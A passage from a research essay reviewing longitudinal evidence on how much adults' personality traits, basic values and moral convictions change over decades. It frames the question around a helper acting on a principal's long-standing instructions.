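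Self-reports and reports by others may also pick up different changes. *Individual Differences in the Effects of Life Events on Personality Trait Change* finds that most effects of life events on personality appear in only one of the two, even though they agree well overall on people's personalities. People know their own worries and beliefs best, but friends may be better judges of whether someone still keeps promises. A change is therefore best supported when it appears in both kinds of report, and estimates from self-reports alone probably include some changes that nobody else would notice.

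### Lasting traits and passing states

Some changes outlast a mood but still fade within a few years. The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack used data from the German Socio-Economic Panel to try to separate these changes from lasting differences. In the panel, the same people answered three questions about each Big Five trait in 2005, 2009, 2013 and 2017.

Schimmack's model first removes measurement error and the effects of two answering habits, agreeing with everything and describing oneself favorably. It then divides the remaining differences between people into a trait, which never changes, and a state, which fades. As the time between two surveys grows, the correlation between them would keep falling toward zero if all these differences faded, but it levels off if some are permanent. The level it reaches is the trait's share of these differences.

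The trait share ranged from 64% for conscientiousness to 74% for extraversion. The rest was state, and about 30% of a state remained after four years. With a trait share of 70%, the corrected correlation would be .70 + .30 × .30 = .79 after four years and .70 + .30 × .30³ = .71 after twelve. Average scores showed no steady trend for any of the five traits. Schimmack concludes that personality is mostly stable in adulthood.

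The same figures can also suggest much less stability. By the formula above, a corrected correlation of .71 means that about 19% of people differ by more than one standard deviation from how they were 12 years earlier. In Schimmack's model, most of these people were temporarily away from their usual level at either the first survey or the second. If the model is right, a helper who noticed such a change could wait a few years before doing anything irreversible, and by then the principal would probably have moved most of the way back.

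Other researchers dispute the finding about averages. Wright and colleagues analyzed eight panels with 166,971 people, including the German one, and found that average personality scores change over a lifetime about as much as life satisfaction or income, and often more. Replication Index's *Personality Development is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticizes a similar analysis of the German data. People of all ages shifted by nearly the same small amount, typically 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations, and the paper interprets this as a sign of historical change rather than aging. Wright and colleagues allowed for history and generation, but only by assuming that these cause irregular ups and downs and that lasting effects come from age.

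The dispute barely affects how many people change greatly. If the standard deviation of individual change is 0.50, adding an average shift of 0.20 raises the share who move more than one standard deviation from about 5% to about 6%.

Whether any part of personality is permanent matters much more. Schimmack's model allows for a permanent part, but 12 years is too short to distinguish a trait that never changes from one that drifts slowly over a lifetime. Over 30 or 50 years, the corrected correlation would stay near .70 if the trait were permanent and would keep falling if it drifted.

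## How much personality traits change

Psychologists once expected an adult's personality to stay almost fixed. The nineteenth-century psychologist William James wrote that character has "set like plaster" by the age of 30, a phrase Paul Costa and Robert McCrae later took up. Graham, Weston and colleagues (2020) recount in *Trajectories of Big Five Personality Traits* that a prominent view in the 1970s was that personality was unstable in nearly everyone. In the 1980s and 1990s, when Costa and McCrae published their evidence, a prominent view was that it was stable in nearly everyone.

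Long-term studies show that average personality trait scores keep changing after age 30. Roberts, Walton and Viechtbauer (2006) combined 92 samples in *Patterns of mean-level change in personality traits across the life course* and found that people became more conscientious, more emotionally stable (less neurotic) and more socially dominant (the assertive side of extraversion). Most of this change happened between ages 20 and 40. Psychologists call the pattern the maturity principle: as people age, they tend to develop traits that help them handle relationships and responsibilities.

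Costa and McCrae have since accepted that neuroticism falls and that agreeableness and conscientiousness rise during adulthood, according to Replication Index's *The Myth of Lifelong Personality Development* (2021). In a 2019 review written with Löckenhoff, they put the change at about one point per decade on a scale with a standard deviation of 10. Over the 30 years in the woman's case, that adds up to 0.3 standard deviations, which her friends might not notice. So if many people change greatly, it is because their changes differ from the average, and correlations are the best guide to how much they differ.

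### Stability at different ages

In 2000 the psychologists Roberts and DelVecchio pooled 3,217 correlations from 152 long-term studies and adjusted them to an interval of 6.7 years. Rank-order stability was .31 in childhood, .54 in the college years, .64 at age 30 and about .74 between 50 and 70. On these figures, personality keeps becoming more stable until about age 50. If the questionnaires had a reliability of .90, the formula from the previous section implies that 26% of college students would change by more than one standard deviation in about seven years, compared with 19% of 30-year-olds and 9% of people between 50 and 70.

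Newer evidence suggests that personality stops becoming more stable much earlier. Bleidorn and colleagues (2022) analyzed stability data on 178,503 people in *Personality Stability and Change*, a meta-analysis of studies published since 2005. Stability again rose through early life, but they found little evidence that it rose after 25. Many of the older studies were small and used questionnaires only loosely related to the Big Five, so the newer result is probably more reliable. It implies that a principal of 55 is about as likely to change as one of 30.

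Stability may fall in old age. Seifert and colleagues analyzed panels of 15,465 Australians and 21,777 Germans, each with four rounds of personality questions. In Australia, stability rose until about age 50 and then declined, whether they compared scores 4, 8 or 12 years apart. The German results were more mixed but generally showed the same pattern. Changes in health accounted for the decline, so studies that lose unhealthy participants can miss it. The plateau may therefore be a reasonable assumption for a healthy 75-year-old.

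### Fifty years of Project Talent

Most of these studies lasted less than ten years. The main exception is Project Talent, which began in 1960 as a survey of American high school students. Damian and colleagues compared the answers 1,795 people gave at about 16 with their answers 50 years later. The original questionnaire had 108 items and measured ten traits, including calmness, tidiness and "mature personality", which covers accepting responsibility, among other things. The follow-up used five of the original items for each trait.

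The average correlation between trait scores at 16 and 66 was .23, or .31 after correction for measurement error. The corrected correlations ranged from .13 for impulsiveness to .43 for mature personality. Damian and colleagues estimate from the uncorrected average that someone in the upper or lower half on a trait at 16 had about a 60% chance of still being in that half at 66.

The formula implies that with a correlation of .31, about 39% of people would move by more than one standard deviation relative to their peers. If the correlation were zero, as it would be for people paired at random, the figure would be 48%. On any single trait, then, people at 66 resembled their teenage selves only a little more than they resembled a random classmate.

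Average scores also shifted, by 0.63 standard deviations on a typical trait, mostly toward maturity. Mature personality rose by 1.64 standard deviations and calmness by 1.07, while vigor did not change. The surviving 1960 records don't distinguish a skipped question from a score of zero, so the teenagers' averages may be too low and the increases somewhat overstated. After adjusting for the switch to a shorter questionnaire, the rise in mature personality shrank to 1.34 and a rise in sociability disappeared, but the average across traits stayed at 0.63.

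Damian and colleagues used the Reliable Change Index to count how many people changed on each of ten traits. The share who reliably changed ranged from 21% for leadership to 61% for mature personality, with an average of 40%. Nearly everyone (98%) reliably changed on at least one trait, but with ten traits, measurement error alone could produce that result for about 40% of people. The finding that 59% changed on four or more traits is stronger evidence of change.

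Most of these people changed in the same direction as everyone else. Calmness rose in 42% and fell in only 3.4%, and chance alone would produce a fall in about 2.5%. Few 16-year-olds would object to becoming calmer and more responsible, so a helper would seldom need to worry about a principal who had changed in that way. Changes against the trend were more common on other traits, with 10% losing self-confidence and 17% losing vigor.

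The whole pattern of a person's traits was also only weakly stable. The average correlation between someone's profile at 16 and at 66 was .37, but Damian and colleagues found a correlation of .25 even when they paired profiles from different people at random, because most people share a common pattern, such as being more sociable than impulsive. When the researchers subtracted the average profile to leave only what was distinctive about each person, the average correlation was .17, against .01 for random pairs. For individuals, it ranged from −.80 to .97.

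### Why age 16 is a misleading start

Project Talent probably overstates how much adults change, because its 50 years include late adolescence and the early twenties, when people's rankings relative to one another change most and average scores rise fastest. Suppose the corrected correlation from 16 to 25 was .60, which is a guess in line with the figures for college students. If later changes were unrelated to earlier ones, the correlation from 25 to 66 would be .31/.60, or about .52. About 31% of people would then move by more than one standard deviation in those 41 years, compared with 39% over the full 50.

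The averages support the same conclusion. Damian and colleagues also had data from a separate sample who took the questionnaire around 2013. In that sample, people in their sixties differed from people in their twenties by only about a quarter of a standard deviation on a typical trait, less than half the shift in Project Talent. The gap could come from people maturing between 16 and their twenties, although differences between generations could also explain it.

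Studies that began in adulthood are rare, and their results vary. Harris, Brett and colleagues (2016) describe two in *Personality Stability From Age 14 to Age 77 Years*. In one, 99 men took a long clinical personality test in middle age and again 30 years later, at an average age of 77. The correlations for its 13 scales ranged from .28 to .74. The other study followed Harvard alumni from about age 22 to 67 and found correlations of .20 for neuroticism, .19 for extraversion and .38 for openness. The Harvard correlations are barely higher than Project Talent's, which is evidence against the idea that most of the change happens before 22. But neither study is conclusive, because the Harvard alumni were unusually privileged men and the other study covered only 99 men, all of whom had survived to be retested.

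### The Scottish study

Harris and colleagues' own study covered an even longer period and seemed to find no lasting stability in personality. In 1950, teachers in Scotland rated 1,208 children of about 14 on six characteristics, including perseverance, conscientiousness and stability of moods, with a single question for each. At 77, 174 of them rated themselves on the same questions and asked a spouse, friend or relative to rate them too. No characteristic had a statistically reliable positive correlation over the 63 years, and the highest correlation was .12.

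The change in raters explains much of this. Even at 77, participants' self-ratings correlated at only .26 to .48 with ratings by people who knew them well. The teachers also tended to rate brighter children more favorably.

Harris and colleagues tried to remove the effect of each group of raters' habits with a more complex model. It estimated the stability of moods at .26 and of conscientiousness at .22, both close to Project Talent's uncorrected average, although only the estimate for moods was statistically reliable. Results also depended on who did the rating in a study of Hawaiian schoolchildren. Teachers' ratings of the children's agreeableness correlated at .08 with the same people's self-ratings some 40 years later, but at .19 with interviewers' ratings. The Scottish result is therefore weak evidence that personality disappears over a lifetime, and even weaker evidence about adults,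 since the study began when participants were 14.

### Do changes add up?

Over shorter periods, most people stay much the same. Damian and colleagues cite two studies of young people that also used the Reliable Change Index. Depending on the trait, 73% to 91% of participants showed no reliable change over four years, and 72% to 84% showed none over eight. In Project Talent, an average of 60% showed no reliable change. The share who changed was about twice as large as in the shorter studies, at 40% compared with about 20%, although the interval was at least six times as long.

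There are two main accounts of what happens in between. In the set-point model, each person has a usual level for each trait and returns to it after a disturbance, so people should change little more over 50 years than over ten. In the cumulative (or plasticity) model, changes persist and later ones add to them, so a helper who waits for a sudden change to fade only postpones the decision.

Damian and colleagues favor the cumulative model. Earlier studies had found average changes of a quarter to a third of a standard deviation per decade. If people tended to return to their earlier levels, the change over 50 years should have been no larger than that, but it was 0.63 standard deviations, and at least 0.9 for several of the traits closest to agreeableness, conscientiousness and emotional stability. This is good evidence that maturing lasts, but weaker evidence about individuals, because everyone's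 usual level could rise with age while each person still returned to their own level after a bad year.

*Individual Differences in Personality Trait Changes Across the Lifespan* (2025), a meta-analysis of 229 long-term studies of 230,492 people, found that people differed more in how they had changed when the interval between tests was longer. It concludes that lasting differences of this kind challenge set-point models. A defender could reply that a set-point model also predicts some growth in these differences at first, until old disturbances fade as fast as new ones arrive. In Schimmack's analysis of the German panel, described in the previous section, this balance comes within about ten years. The differences would have to keep growing after that to rule out set points.

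Both accounts may be partly right. The yearly German tests showed that scores that change from one year to the next often move back, but over half a century people's rankings relative to one another change a great deal. A combination of temporary changes and slow, lasting ones would produce both results.

### How average traits move

The newest large study of average trait scores is Wright and colleagues' analysis of the eight panels, from the United States, Germany, Australia and the Netherlands. They estimated the average score at every age from 15 to 90 and measured change in two ways. Net change is the difference between the averages at 15 and at 90. Cumulative change adds up the size of each yearly change, up or down, so a trait that rises and later falls back has a small net change but a large cumulative one.

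The table compares their results with those of Graham and colleagues, who studied more than 60,000 people in 16 samples, most of them middle-aged or older. All figures are in standard deviations.

| Trait | Net change from 15 to 90 (eight panels) | Cumulative change from 15 to 90 (eight panels) | Change per decade (16 samples) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | −0.78 | 1.29 | −0.09 |
| Agreeableness | +0.22 | 1.48 | +0.02 |
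| Conscientiousness | +0.48 | 1.91 | −0.05 |
| Neuroticism | −0.40 | 1.43 | −0.05 |
| Openness | −0.54 | 1.58 | −0.09 |

The large cumulative figures probably overstate how much traits change. Each yearly average contains some random error, and adding up movements regardless of direction counts that error as change.

Over 75 years, Graham and colleagues' rates would add up to −0.68 for extraversion and −0.38 for neuroticism, close to the net changes in the eight panels. The results clearly differ for conscientiousness, which rises in one study and falls in the other, mostly because of the participants' ages. Within Graham and colleagues' samples, conscientiousness rose somewhat among people who were under 60 at the start and fell among those who were older. A study that begins at 15 captures the whole rise, whereas a study mainly of older people captures mostly the decline. Graham and colleagues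 suggest that retirees have less need to be punctual and organized, so they gradually stop practicing those habits.

Neuroticism declines for most of adulthood and may increase again late in life, perhaps because people worry about illness and death. Graham and colleagues found an overall decline that was not statistically significant by their standard, while Bleidorn and colleagues found that emotional stability, the opposite of neuroticism, increases throughout life, and by more than earlier research had suggested. Different questionnaires may partly explain the disagreement, because the choice of questionnaire accounted for some of the differences in neuroticism among Graham and colleagues' 16 samples.

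Measured changes in extraversion depend on which part of the trait a questionnaire emphasizes. Roberts and colleagues found that social dominance rises in young adulthood, while social vitality (being lively and outgoing) rises in adolescence and falls in old age. Project Talent fits this pattern, since leadership rose by 0.48 and sociability hardly changed once the questionnaires were made comparable. A questionnaire with many items about parties will therefore show a steeper decline than one with many items about taking charge.

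The evidence is least settled for agreeableness. Roberts and colleagues found that it changed only in old age. Graham and colleagues could study it in 11 samples. It reliably increased in five, mainly among younger people, and reliably decreased in two. Questionnaires define the trait differently, and the samples come from different countries and generations, so there may be no single true trend.

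All these trends are slow. Even extraversion, the trait with the largest net change, falls by only about 0.1 standard deviations per decade.

### What the public expects

Wright and colleagues also asked 887 Americans how much 25 characteristics change, on average, between ages 15 and 90. On a scale from 0 (not at all) to 11 (a lot), the Big Five traits received an average rating of 5.4, and all five were among the seven characteristics people thought most stable. Extraversion had the lowest rating, 4.6. Yet it had the sixth-largest net change of the 32 characteristics the researchers measured in the panels, ahead of income and life satisfaction.

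The survey shows that people underestimate personality change relative to other things. It doesn't show that they underestimate it in absolute terms, because nobody can convert a rating of 5 into standard deviations. People also had a fair sense of which characteristics change more. Across the 24 characteristics with both kinds of data, their ratings correlated at .59 with net change and .55 with cumulative change.

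Wright and colleagues suggest that people think of personality as a true self, so they describe someone who has improved as having uncovered who they really were. If so, a person who has changed a great deal may sincerely deny having changed.

### How much individuals differ in their change

The 2025 meta-analysis found that people differ in how they change on all five traits, most on neuroticism and least on openness and agreeableness. These differences were largest in childhood and shrank during young adulthood, but they never disappeared. They were smallest at ages ranging from 30 to 75, depending on the trait, so there is no single age after which a helper can stop expecting change.

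They were also larger for narrow traits, such as tidiness, than for broad ones, such as conscientiousness. Bleidorn and colleagues similarly found narrow traits less stable. This may be partly because narrow scales have fewer questions and so more error. But a broad score can also hide real changes, for example when someone becomes tidier but less reliable. Friends and helpers deal with the narrow traits, and may notice a change that doesn't show up on a Big Five questionnaire.

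Graham and colleagues' results can be used to roughly estimate the size of these differences. They separated the variation in scores into lasting differences between people and differences in the same person's scores over time. On average, the lasting share ranged from 64% for agreeableness to 72% for extraversion. If we treat these shares as correlations, two scores from the same person typically differ by 0.75 to 0.85 standard deviations. That includes measurement error, so the true change is smaller, but it is still large compared with an average trend of 0.1 standard deviations per decade. A helper who knows a principal's age therefore knows little about how that principal will change.

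### Stability over longer intervals

Estimates of change over a whole adult life have to be extrapolated from shorter studies, and the result depends heavily on the method. The simplest method assumes that the correlation between earlier and later scores falls by the same proportion every year. Replication Index's *The Hierarchy of Consistency Revisited* (2019) describes a 1984 analysis by Conley, who estimated a yearly stability of .98 for personality after correcting for unreliability. Most of the studies he used lasted under ten years. At that rate, the correlation over 50 years would be .36.

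Small differences in yearly stability become large over decades. Replication Index's *Personality Over Time* (2021) derives a yearly stability of .96 from a set of small early studies, which implies about .65 after ten years and only .13 after 50. Project Talent found .31 after 50 years, even though its participants were first tested at 16. Replication Index notes that the yearly rate may not be constant. If part of a trait is permanent, the correlation eventually levels off. Fraley and Roberts, whose 2005 models Damian and colleagues used for their predictions, expected it to level off at about .20 for people first tested in adolescence, without correction for measurement error. Schimmack's estimates for German adults imply a much higher floor of about .70 after correction.

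If changes follow a bell curve, a yearly stability of .98 implies that 29% of people would change by more than one standard deviation on a given trait over the 30 years between the woman's two instructions. If stability instead stops falling at .70, 20% would change that much. About 4% of people would change by more than two standard deviations in the first case, and about 1% in the second. An average shift of 0.3 standard deviations would raise the 29% to about 32%.

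These percentages are for one trait at a time. If the five traits changed independently, between two-thirds and four-fifths of adults would change by more than one standard deviation on at least one of them over 30 years. Few of those people would seem like someone else to their friends, so a change of that size on any one trait is not enough reason to doubt that a principal is still the same person.

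The table applies both assumptions to other intervals. All correlations are corrected for measurement error. The percentages are the share of people who would change by more than one standard deviation on one trait, and an asterisk marks an extrapolation beyond most of the data. The two assumptions give similar results at about 20 years and differ most at 50 years, where the only direct measurement is Project Talent's correlation of .31.

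| Years between tests | If stability is .98 every year | If part of the trait is permanent |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | .90 (2%) | .77 (14%) |
| 10 | .82 (10%) | .71 (19%) |
| 20 | .67* (22%) | .70* (20%) |
| 50 | .36* (38%) | .70* (20%) |

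## How much basic values change

Basic values seem to change about as fast as personality traits. They often look less stable in published figures, mostly because the questionnaires measure them less precisely. The evidence on values covers shorter periods than the evidence on traits. The longest interval with a usable correlation is 12 years, much shorter than the 30 years between the woman's two instructions.

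### Questionnaires and centering

Most researchers use one of two questionnaires that Schwartz and colleagues developed. In the Schwartz Value Survey, people rate 56 or 57 terms, such as "equality (equal opportunity for all)", as guiding principles in their lives, from −1 (opposed to my principles) to 7 (of supreme importance). Most of the scale is positive because people seldom reject a value outright. *The Structure of Intra-Individual Value Change* (Bardi, Lee and colleagues, 2009) reports that 71% of one group of students never used the −1. The Portrait Values Questionnaire uses the short portraits of imaginary people described in the first section. Smallenbroek and colleagues note that it is easier for children and others who find abstract terms difficult.

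Some people rate nearly everything as important, so researchers center the scores by subtracting each person's average rating. The table illustrates this with invented ratings of four values by the woman in the example. Her average rating is 4 at age 30 and 6 at age 60.

| Value | Rating at 30 | Rating at 60 | Centered at 30 | Centered at 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 6 | 6 | +2 | 0 |
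| Benevolence | 5 | 6 | +1 | 0 |
| Power | 3 | 5 | −1 | −1 |
| Tradition | 2 | 7 | −2 | +1 |

Her raw ratings suggest that she values self-direction as much as ever and cares more about power than she used to. Her centered scores show that tradition has replaced self-direction as her top value, and that power matters no more to her than before, relative to her other values.

Centering also removes some influences that have little to do with people's priorities. For example, Smallenbroek and Stanciu (2024) found in *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* that ratings of every value rose with economic growth and fell with unemployment. But a person's centered changes always add up to zero, so they cannot show that someone has come to care more about everything.

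### Stability over a few years

Values are fairly stable over four years, even among people in their twenties. Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues (2016), in *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, gave the portrait questionnaire to 270 Italians aged 20 to 28 three times at four-year intervals. The average correlation for the ten values was .69 over the first four years and .77 over the second four. Assuming the questionnaire had a reliability of .80, the formula from the section on measurement implies that about 6% of participants moved by more than one standard deviation on a given value in the first period, and almost nobody did in the second.

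Milfont, Milojev and Sibley (2016), in *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood*, followed 3,962 New Zealanders aged 25 to 75 for three years and concluded that their value priorities were highly stable. The exception was women's conservation values, which were most stable at age 50 and less so afterward. *Intra-Individual Value Change in Adulthood* (2019), a review of 25 adult samples, reports moderate to high rank-order stability, even when people went through potentially life-changing events. Average scores shifted only slightly, and seldom in the way theory or comparisons between age groups had predicted.

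Bardi and colleagues found much lower correlations, from .26 for power to .58 for self-direction, when they tested 135 Australian adults twice, two years apart. These people were 39 on average, and it would be surprising if they had changed more in two years than young Italians did in four. Much of the gap may be due to the different kind of questionnaire they answered, in which people repeatedly pick the most and least important values from a set of six.

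An average across all ten values may also exaggerate how much a person's most important values change. Lake and colleagues found that values were much more stable in people who considered them highly important, whereas traits were about equally stable in people who scored high and low on them. This may be because strong motives guide behavior in many situations, while circumstances easily override weak ones. If so, a principal is less likely to abandon a highly important value than the average suggests, and more likely to change their mind about values that never mattered much to them.

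### Opposed values move in opposite directions

When one value becomes more important to a person, the values opposite it on Schwartz's circle tend to become less important. Bardi and colleagues tested this in four groups: 811 teenagers in and around Germany over nine months, 129 British students over a year, another 119 over three months, and the 135 Australians. They measured how much each person's score on each value changed and mapped the changes, placing values close together if they tended to rise and fall in the same people. In all four groups, the map resembled Schwartz's circle. Someone who came to care more about tradition typically also came to care a little more about conformity and a little less about self-direction.

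Bardi and colleagues suggest that people change this way to avoid constant inner conflict. For example, an employee who came to care more about both conformity and independence would be torn between complying and refusing whenever a manager asked for something objectionable. After enough of these conflicts, the employee would probably come to care less about one of the two values.

Centering could produce part of this pattern artificially, since a rise in one value forces a fall in others. But it can't explain why neighboring values move together. If tradition rises by nine points and nothing else changes, centering spreads the compensating fall equally over the other nine values, including conformity, which should rise with tradition because the two are neighbors. Vecchione and colleagues later found the same pattern in their Italian sample.

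The pattern is a tendency with many exceptions. The two axes of the map accounted for only about a third of the variation in people's changes, and universalism and benevolence swapped places in three of the four groups. Still, the pattern supports using the axis from openness to conservation to set a threshold for large change. Because changes in neighboring values tend to go together, they are less likely to cancel out along this axis, so a real shift toward tradition and obedience should show up there.

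### Twelve years in the Netherlands

The best evidence over a longer period comes from a Dutch panel. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022) analyzed the answers of 1,599 people, aged 16 to 84 at the start, who completed all seven surveys of values between 2008 and 2020. The surveys used 36 terms from an older list by the psychologist Milton Rokeach, which the researchers sorted into nine of Schwartz's ten values. The surveys didn't cover the tenth, tradition, so they would have missed part of the woman's change.

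The average correlation over 12 years was .44. Without correction for error, this would mean that 34% of people moved by more than one standard deviation on a given value. But the correlation was already only .54 between surveys one year apart, and still about .53 between surveys three years apart. If real change had caused the low correlation after one year, two more years should have lowered it much further. Most of the shortfall from a perfect correlation must therefore come from measurement error and passing moods.

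How much remains after correction depends on the method:

- The reliabilities of the seven values with more than one question average .69. Dividing .44 by .69 gives a corrected correlation of .64, which implies that 24% of people moved by more than one standard deviation in 12 years.
- The one-year correlation can serve as the reliability instead, which treats everything that fades within a year as error. Dividing .44 by .54 gives about .82, which implies that 10% moved that far.

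The lower figure is probably closer to the truth about lasting change, because a third method gives a similar result. Leijen and colleagues also fitted a straight line to each person's seven scores. They estimated from the differences in slope that a typical person drifts about 0.6 standard deviations from the average trend in 12 years. If drift follows a bell curve, about 10% of people drift by more than one standard deviation. This share ranges from about 5% for conformity to 18% for power, which the surveys measured with a single question.

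Only 24% of the people who answered in 2008 completed all seven surveys, and those who did were somewhat older and slightly better educated. If people who went through major upheavals were more likely to drop out, all these figures understate how much values change.

A few people in the panel may have changed their values a great deal. Leijen and colleagues compared each person's ranking of the nine values in 2008 with their ranking in 2020. The median correlation was .70, but a quarter of people had correlations below .47, and the lowest was −.97, an almost complete reversal. The very low correlations could come from people who truly changed their priorities or from people who answered carelessly.

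### What "half the variation" means

Smallenbroek and Stanciu studied 10,860 people from the same panel, including everyone aged 25 to 70 who had answered all the value questions at least once between 2008 and 2019. Depending on the value, 45% to 59% of the variation in scores was between people, and the rest was variation in the same person's scores over time.

Variation within persons is the scatter of each person's scores around their own average. It includes lasting change, but also the effects of moods, misread questions and careless answers. If the questionnaire had a reliability of .50, exactly half of the variation would lie within persons even if nobody's values had changed. A figure of one half therefore doesn't mean that half of a person's values change.

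To isolate lasting change, Smallenbroek and Stanciu estimated how much of the variation came from steady trends that differed from person to person. These trends explained only 1.2% to 2.4% of it.

That small share can understate long-term change, because steady trends add up. Someone who drifts by 0.05 standard deviations a year moves only 0.15 in three years, which is hard to detect among noisy answers, but 1.5 in thirty years at the same pace. The people in this study answered only about three surveys on average, so their trends had little time to build up. In the two longer German panels that Smallenbroek and colleagues analyzed, individual trends explained more of the variation, about 3% to 5.5% over 18 years and 5% to 10% over 26 years. The questionnaires differed, so the comparison is rough, but the larger shares are what we would expect if some people keep drifting.

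### Do values settle in early adulthood?

The political scientist Ronald Inglehart popularized the formative-years hypothesis, which is that people acquire their values while growing up and then largely keep them. Under this hypothesis, a society's values change mainly because younger generations replace older ones. If this were right, a helper who began working for someone aged 30 could expect that person's values to change little.

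Values change most in the young. *Stability and change of basic personal values* (2025), a study of 465 students aged 15 to 18, found correlations of only .30 to .56 between values measured three years apart. In the Dutch panel, the youngest generation's values were also the least stable, as the table shows.

| Generation | People | Average age in 2008 | Correlation over 12 years | Average correlation between a person's two rankings |
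|---|---|---|---|---|
| Millennials | 106 | 21 | .34 | .48 |
| Generation X | 343 | 37 | .43 | .56 |
| Baby boomers | 865 | 54 | .47 | .64 |
| Silent generation | 285 | 68 | .40 | .62 |

As with trait profiles, the last column overstates people's stability, because most people rank benevolence high and power low. Among the 465 students, the average correlation was .66 for the whole profile but .45 for the part distinctive to each person.

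Average scores followed the same pattern. Over the 12 years, the Millennials came to care more about benevolence, universalism, self-direction and security, and less about power and stimulation. Their stimulation score fell by roughly half a point on a seven-point scale, about three times as much as the baby boomers' score did. The sample included only 106 Millennials, so the estimates for them are imprecise.

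The German panels suggest that values keep changing until about age 40. One followed 242 highly educated peace activists and sympathizers from an average age of 28 to 46. The importance they placed on conservation values rose steadily, by nearly 0.4 standard deviations. Openness to change dipped during their thirties and then recovered.

The other panel followed 7,833 people from the general population, whose average age was about 21 in 1990 and 45 in 2016. Openness fell and conservation rose, each by more than half a standard deviation, and most of the change came between the mid-twenties and the mid-thirties. But this panel measured conservation by asking how important it was to have a happy relationship and children. Those goals naturally matter more at 35 than at 21, and someone could start wanting a family without becoming more attached to custom or obedience. The activists answered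 questions about social order, politeness and respect for tradition, so their smaller rise is better evidence of growing conservatism in Schwartz's sense.

Some change continues after 40. Smallenbroek and Stanciu found that universalism rose at every age, by about 0.02 standard deviations a year. Benevolence and conformity tended to rise in younger adults and fall in older ones. Leijen and colleagues, however, found that younger generations valued hedonism more than older ones, but no generation came to value it more or less over the 12 years, as the formative-years hypothesis predicts.

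The two Dutch studies used the same panel but explain most of the other differences between young and old differently. Leijen and colleagues attribute them mainly to generation, while Smallenbroek and Stanciu attribute them mainly to age. The hypothesis therefore seems partly right about averages, but it is less helpful for understanding individuals, whose changes can cancel out in an average.

### Age differences at three levels of detail

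Age is only weakly related to what a particular person values. *Human Values Across the Lifespan* (Gvirtz, Montecchi and colleagues, 2025) analyzed answers from 80,814 people aged 18 to 75 who took an online quiz that matched them with Star Wars characters. When the researchers predicted each person's age from their answers, the four broad groups of values explained about 4% of the variation in age, the ten basic values about 10%, and the 20 separate questions about 12%.

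The researchers also drew random pairs of people and used their answers to guess who was older. The guesses were right about 56% of the time using the four broad groups of values and 62% using the 20 separate questions, compared with 50% by chance. For people more than 35 years apart, guesses based on the separate questions were right about 81% of the time.

Combining values into broad groups loses information because the values within a group can move in different directions. Achievement and power both belong to self-enhancement, but after accounting for the other values, people who valued achievement more tended to be younger, while those who valued power more tended to be older. Of the two questions about tradition, the one about respect for tradition was linked to being older, while the one about religion had no reliable link with age. A broad score could therefore understate a change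 like the woman's, in which religion was central.

Gvirtz and colleagues compared different people at each age, so some of these differences may be due to generation rather than aging. Participants chose to take the quiz, their average age was 27.5, and some ages had as few as 25 people. With two questions per value, reliability was low, at .29 for security.

### Values compared with traits

The fairest way to compare the stability of values and personality traits is to measure both in the same people over the same interval. Thalmayer, Saucier and colleagues (2019), in *Ethics-Relevant Values in Adulthood*, surveyed 864 American adults up to four times over three years. Most of their scales measured values outside Schwartz's list, such as materialism and putting one's own interests first. Correlations between scores three years apart ranged from .54 to .75 for the values and from .68 to .84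 for broad personality traits.

Measurement error could account for much of that gap, since several of the value scales had only four questions. One scale, on self-interest, had a four-year correlation of .65 in an earlier sample and a reliability of .70. Correcting for that reliability raises the correlation to .93. The correlations for values also didn't fall noticeably faster over time than those for traits. The correlation for materialism fell from .82 after one year to .75 after three, while the one for honesty, measured as a trait, fell from .76 to .68.

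Average changes were also slow. Self-interest declined by about 0.19 standard deviations per decade. At that pace, the average person would take about 52 years to change by one standard deviation.

Ratings by other people also suggest that values are stable. In *Rank-Order Consistency and Profile Stability of Self- and Informant-Reports of Personal Values*, Dobewall and Aavik found that other people's ratings of someone's values were as stable over three years as the person's own ratings, and as stable as ratings of personality traits. But friends may keep an old impression of someone who has changed, which makes this evidence weaker than it looks.

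The corrected correlation for values in the Dutch panel was between .64 and .82 over 12 years. The correlation for traits over the same interval is .71 or .78, depending on which of the previous section's two assumptions is used, so values and traits do not clearly differ in stability.

A large meta-analysis could narrow these ranges. Jin's master's thesis, *Stability and change in values* (2010), combined the longitudinal studies then available, but the Dutch, German and Italian results appeared later. No meta-analysis of value stability from 2025 or 2026 seems to have replaced it.

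Correlations over 20 years or more, corrected for error, are scarce for Schwartz's values. The German general-population panel lasted long enough, but Smallenbroek and colleagues report correlations only between one survey and the next. Any figure for the 30 years between the woman's instructions is therefore an extrapolation from the 12 Dutch years:

| Assumption | Share moving more than one standard deviation on one value in 30 years |
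|---|---|
| Change levels off after 12 years | 10% |
| Change continues, with the one-year correlation as reliability | 28% |
| Change continues, with the average reliability of .69 | 39% |

The middle figure implies a yearly stability of about .98, the same as Conley's estimate for traits. All three figures are based on the assumption that changes follow a bell curve, but the long tail in the Dutch rankings suggests that very large changes could be more common than that implies.

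## How much moral and political convictions change

Convictions, meaning firmly held moral or political beliefs, should be measured separately from values because they can change while values stay the same. For example, a woman who ranks benevolence above all other values might oppose abortion at 30 out of concern for unborn children and support it at 60 out of concern for women. Schwartz's questionnaires, which measure values, might not detect the change, but her friends would notice it, and so would a helper with standing instructions from her to fund one side.

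### Lasting change or wavering

Most evidence on convictions comes from surveys that ask the same people the same question several times. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) compares two accounts of why people's answers change. In the active updating model, people revise their view in response to something new, and any later change starts from the revised view. In the settled dispositions model, people formed their position before the study began, and a news story or a careless reading of the question may temporarily move their answers away from it.

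Two surveys cannot tell the models apart. Suppose a man says yes to a question and two years later says no. If he has updated his view, he will probably say no again in a third survey. If his position is settled, one of his two answers was a deviation from it, and since we don't know which, his third answer is equally likely to match either. Across many people, then, the second answer should predict the third better than the first does if people update, and the two should predict it equally well if people are settled. Kiley and Vaisey put this into one equation:

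expected third answer = α + β × [φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer].

Here α is a constant, and β measures how well the earlier answers predict the third, from 0 if people answer at random to nearly 1 if they are very consistent. The weight φ, which distinguishes the models, is .5 if everyone is settled and rises toward 1 as lasting changes become more important.

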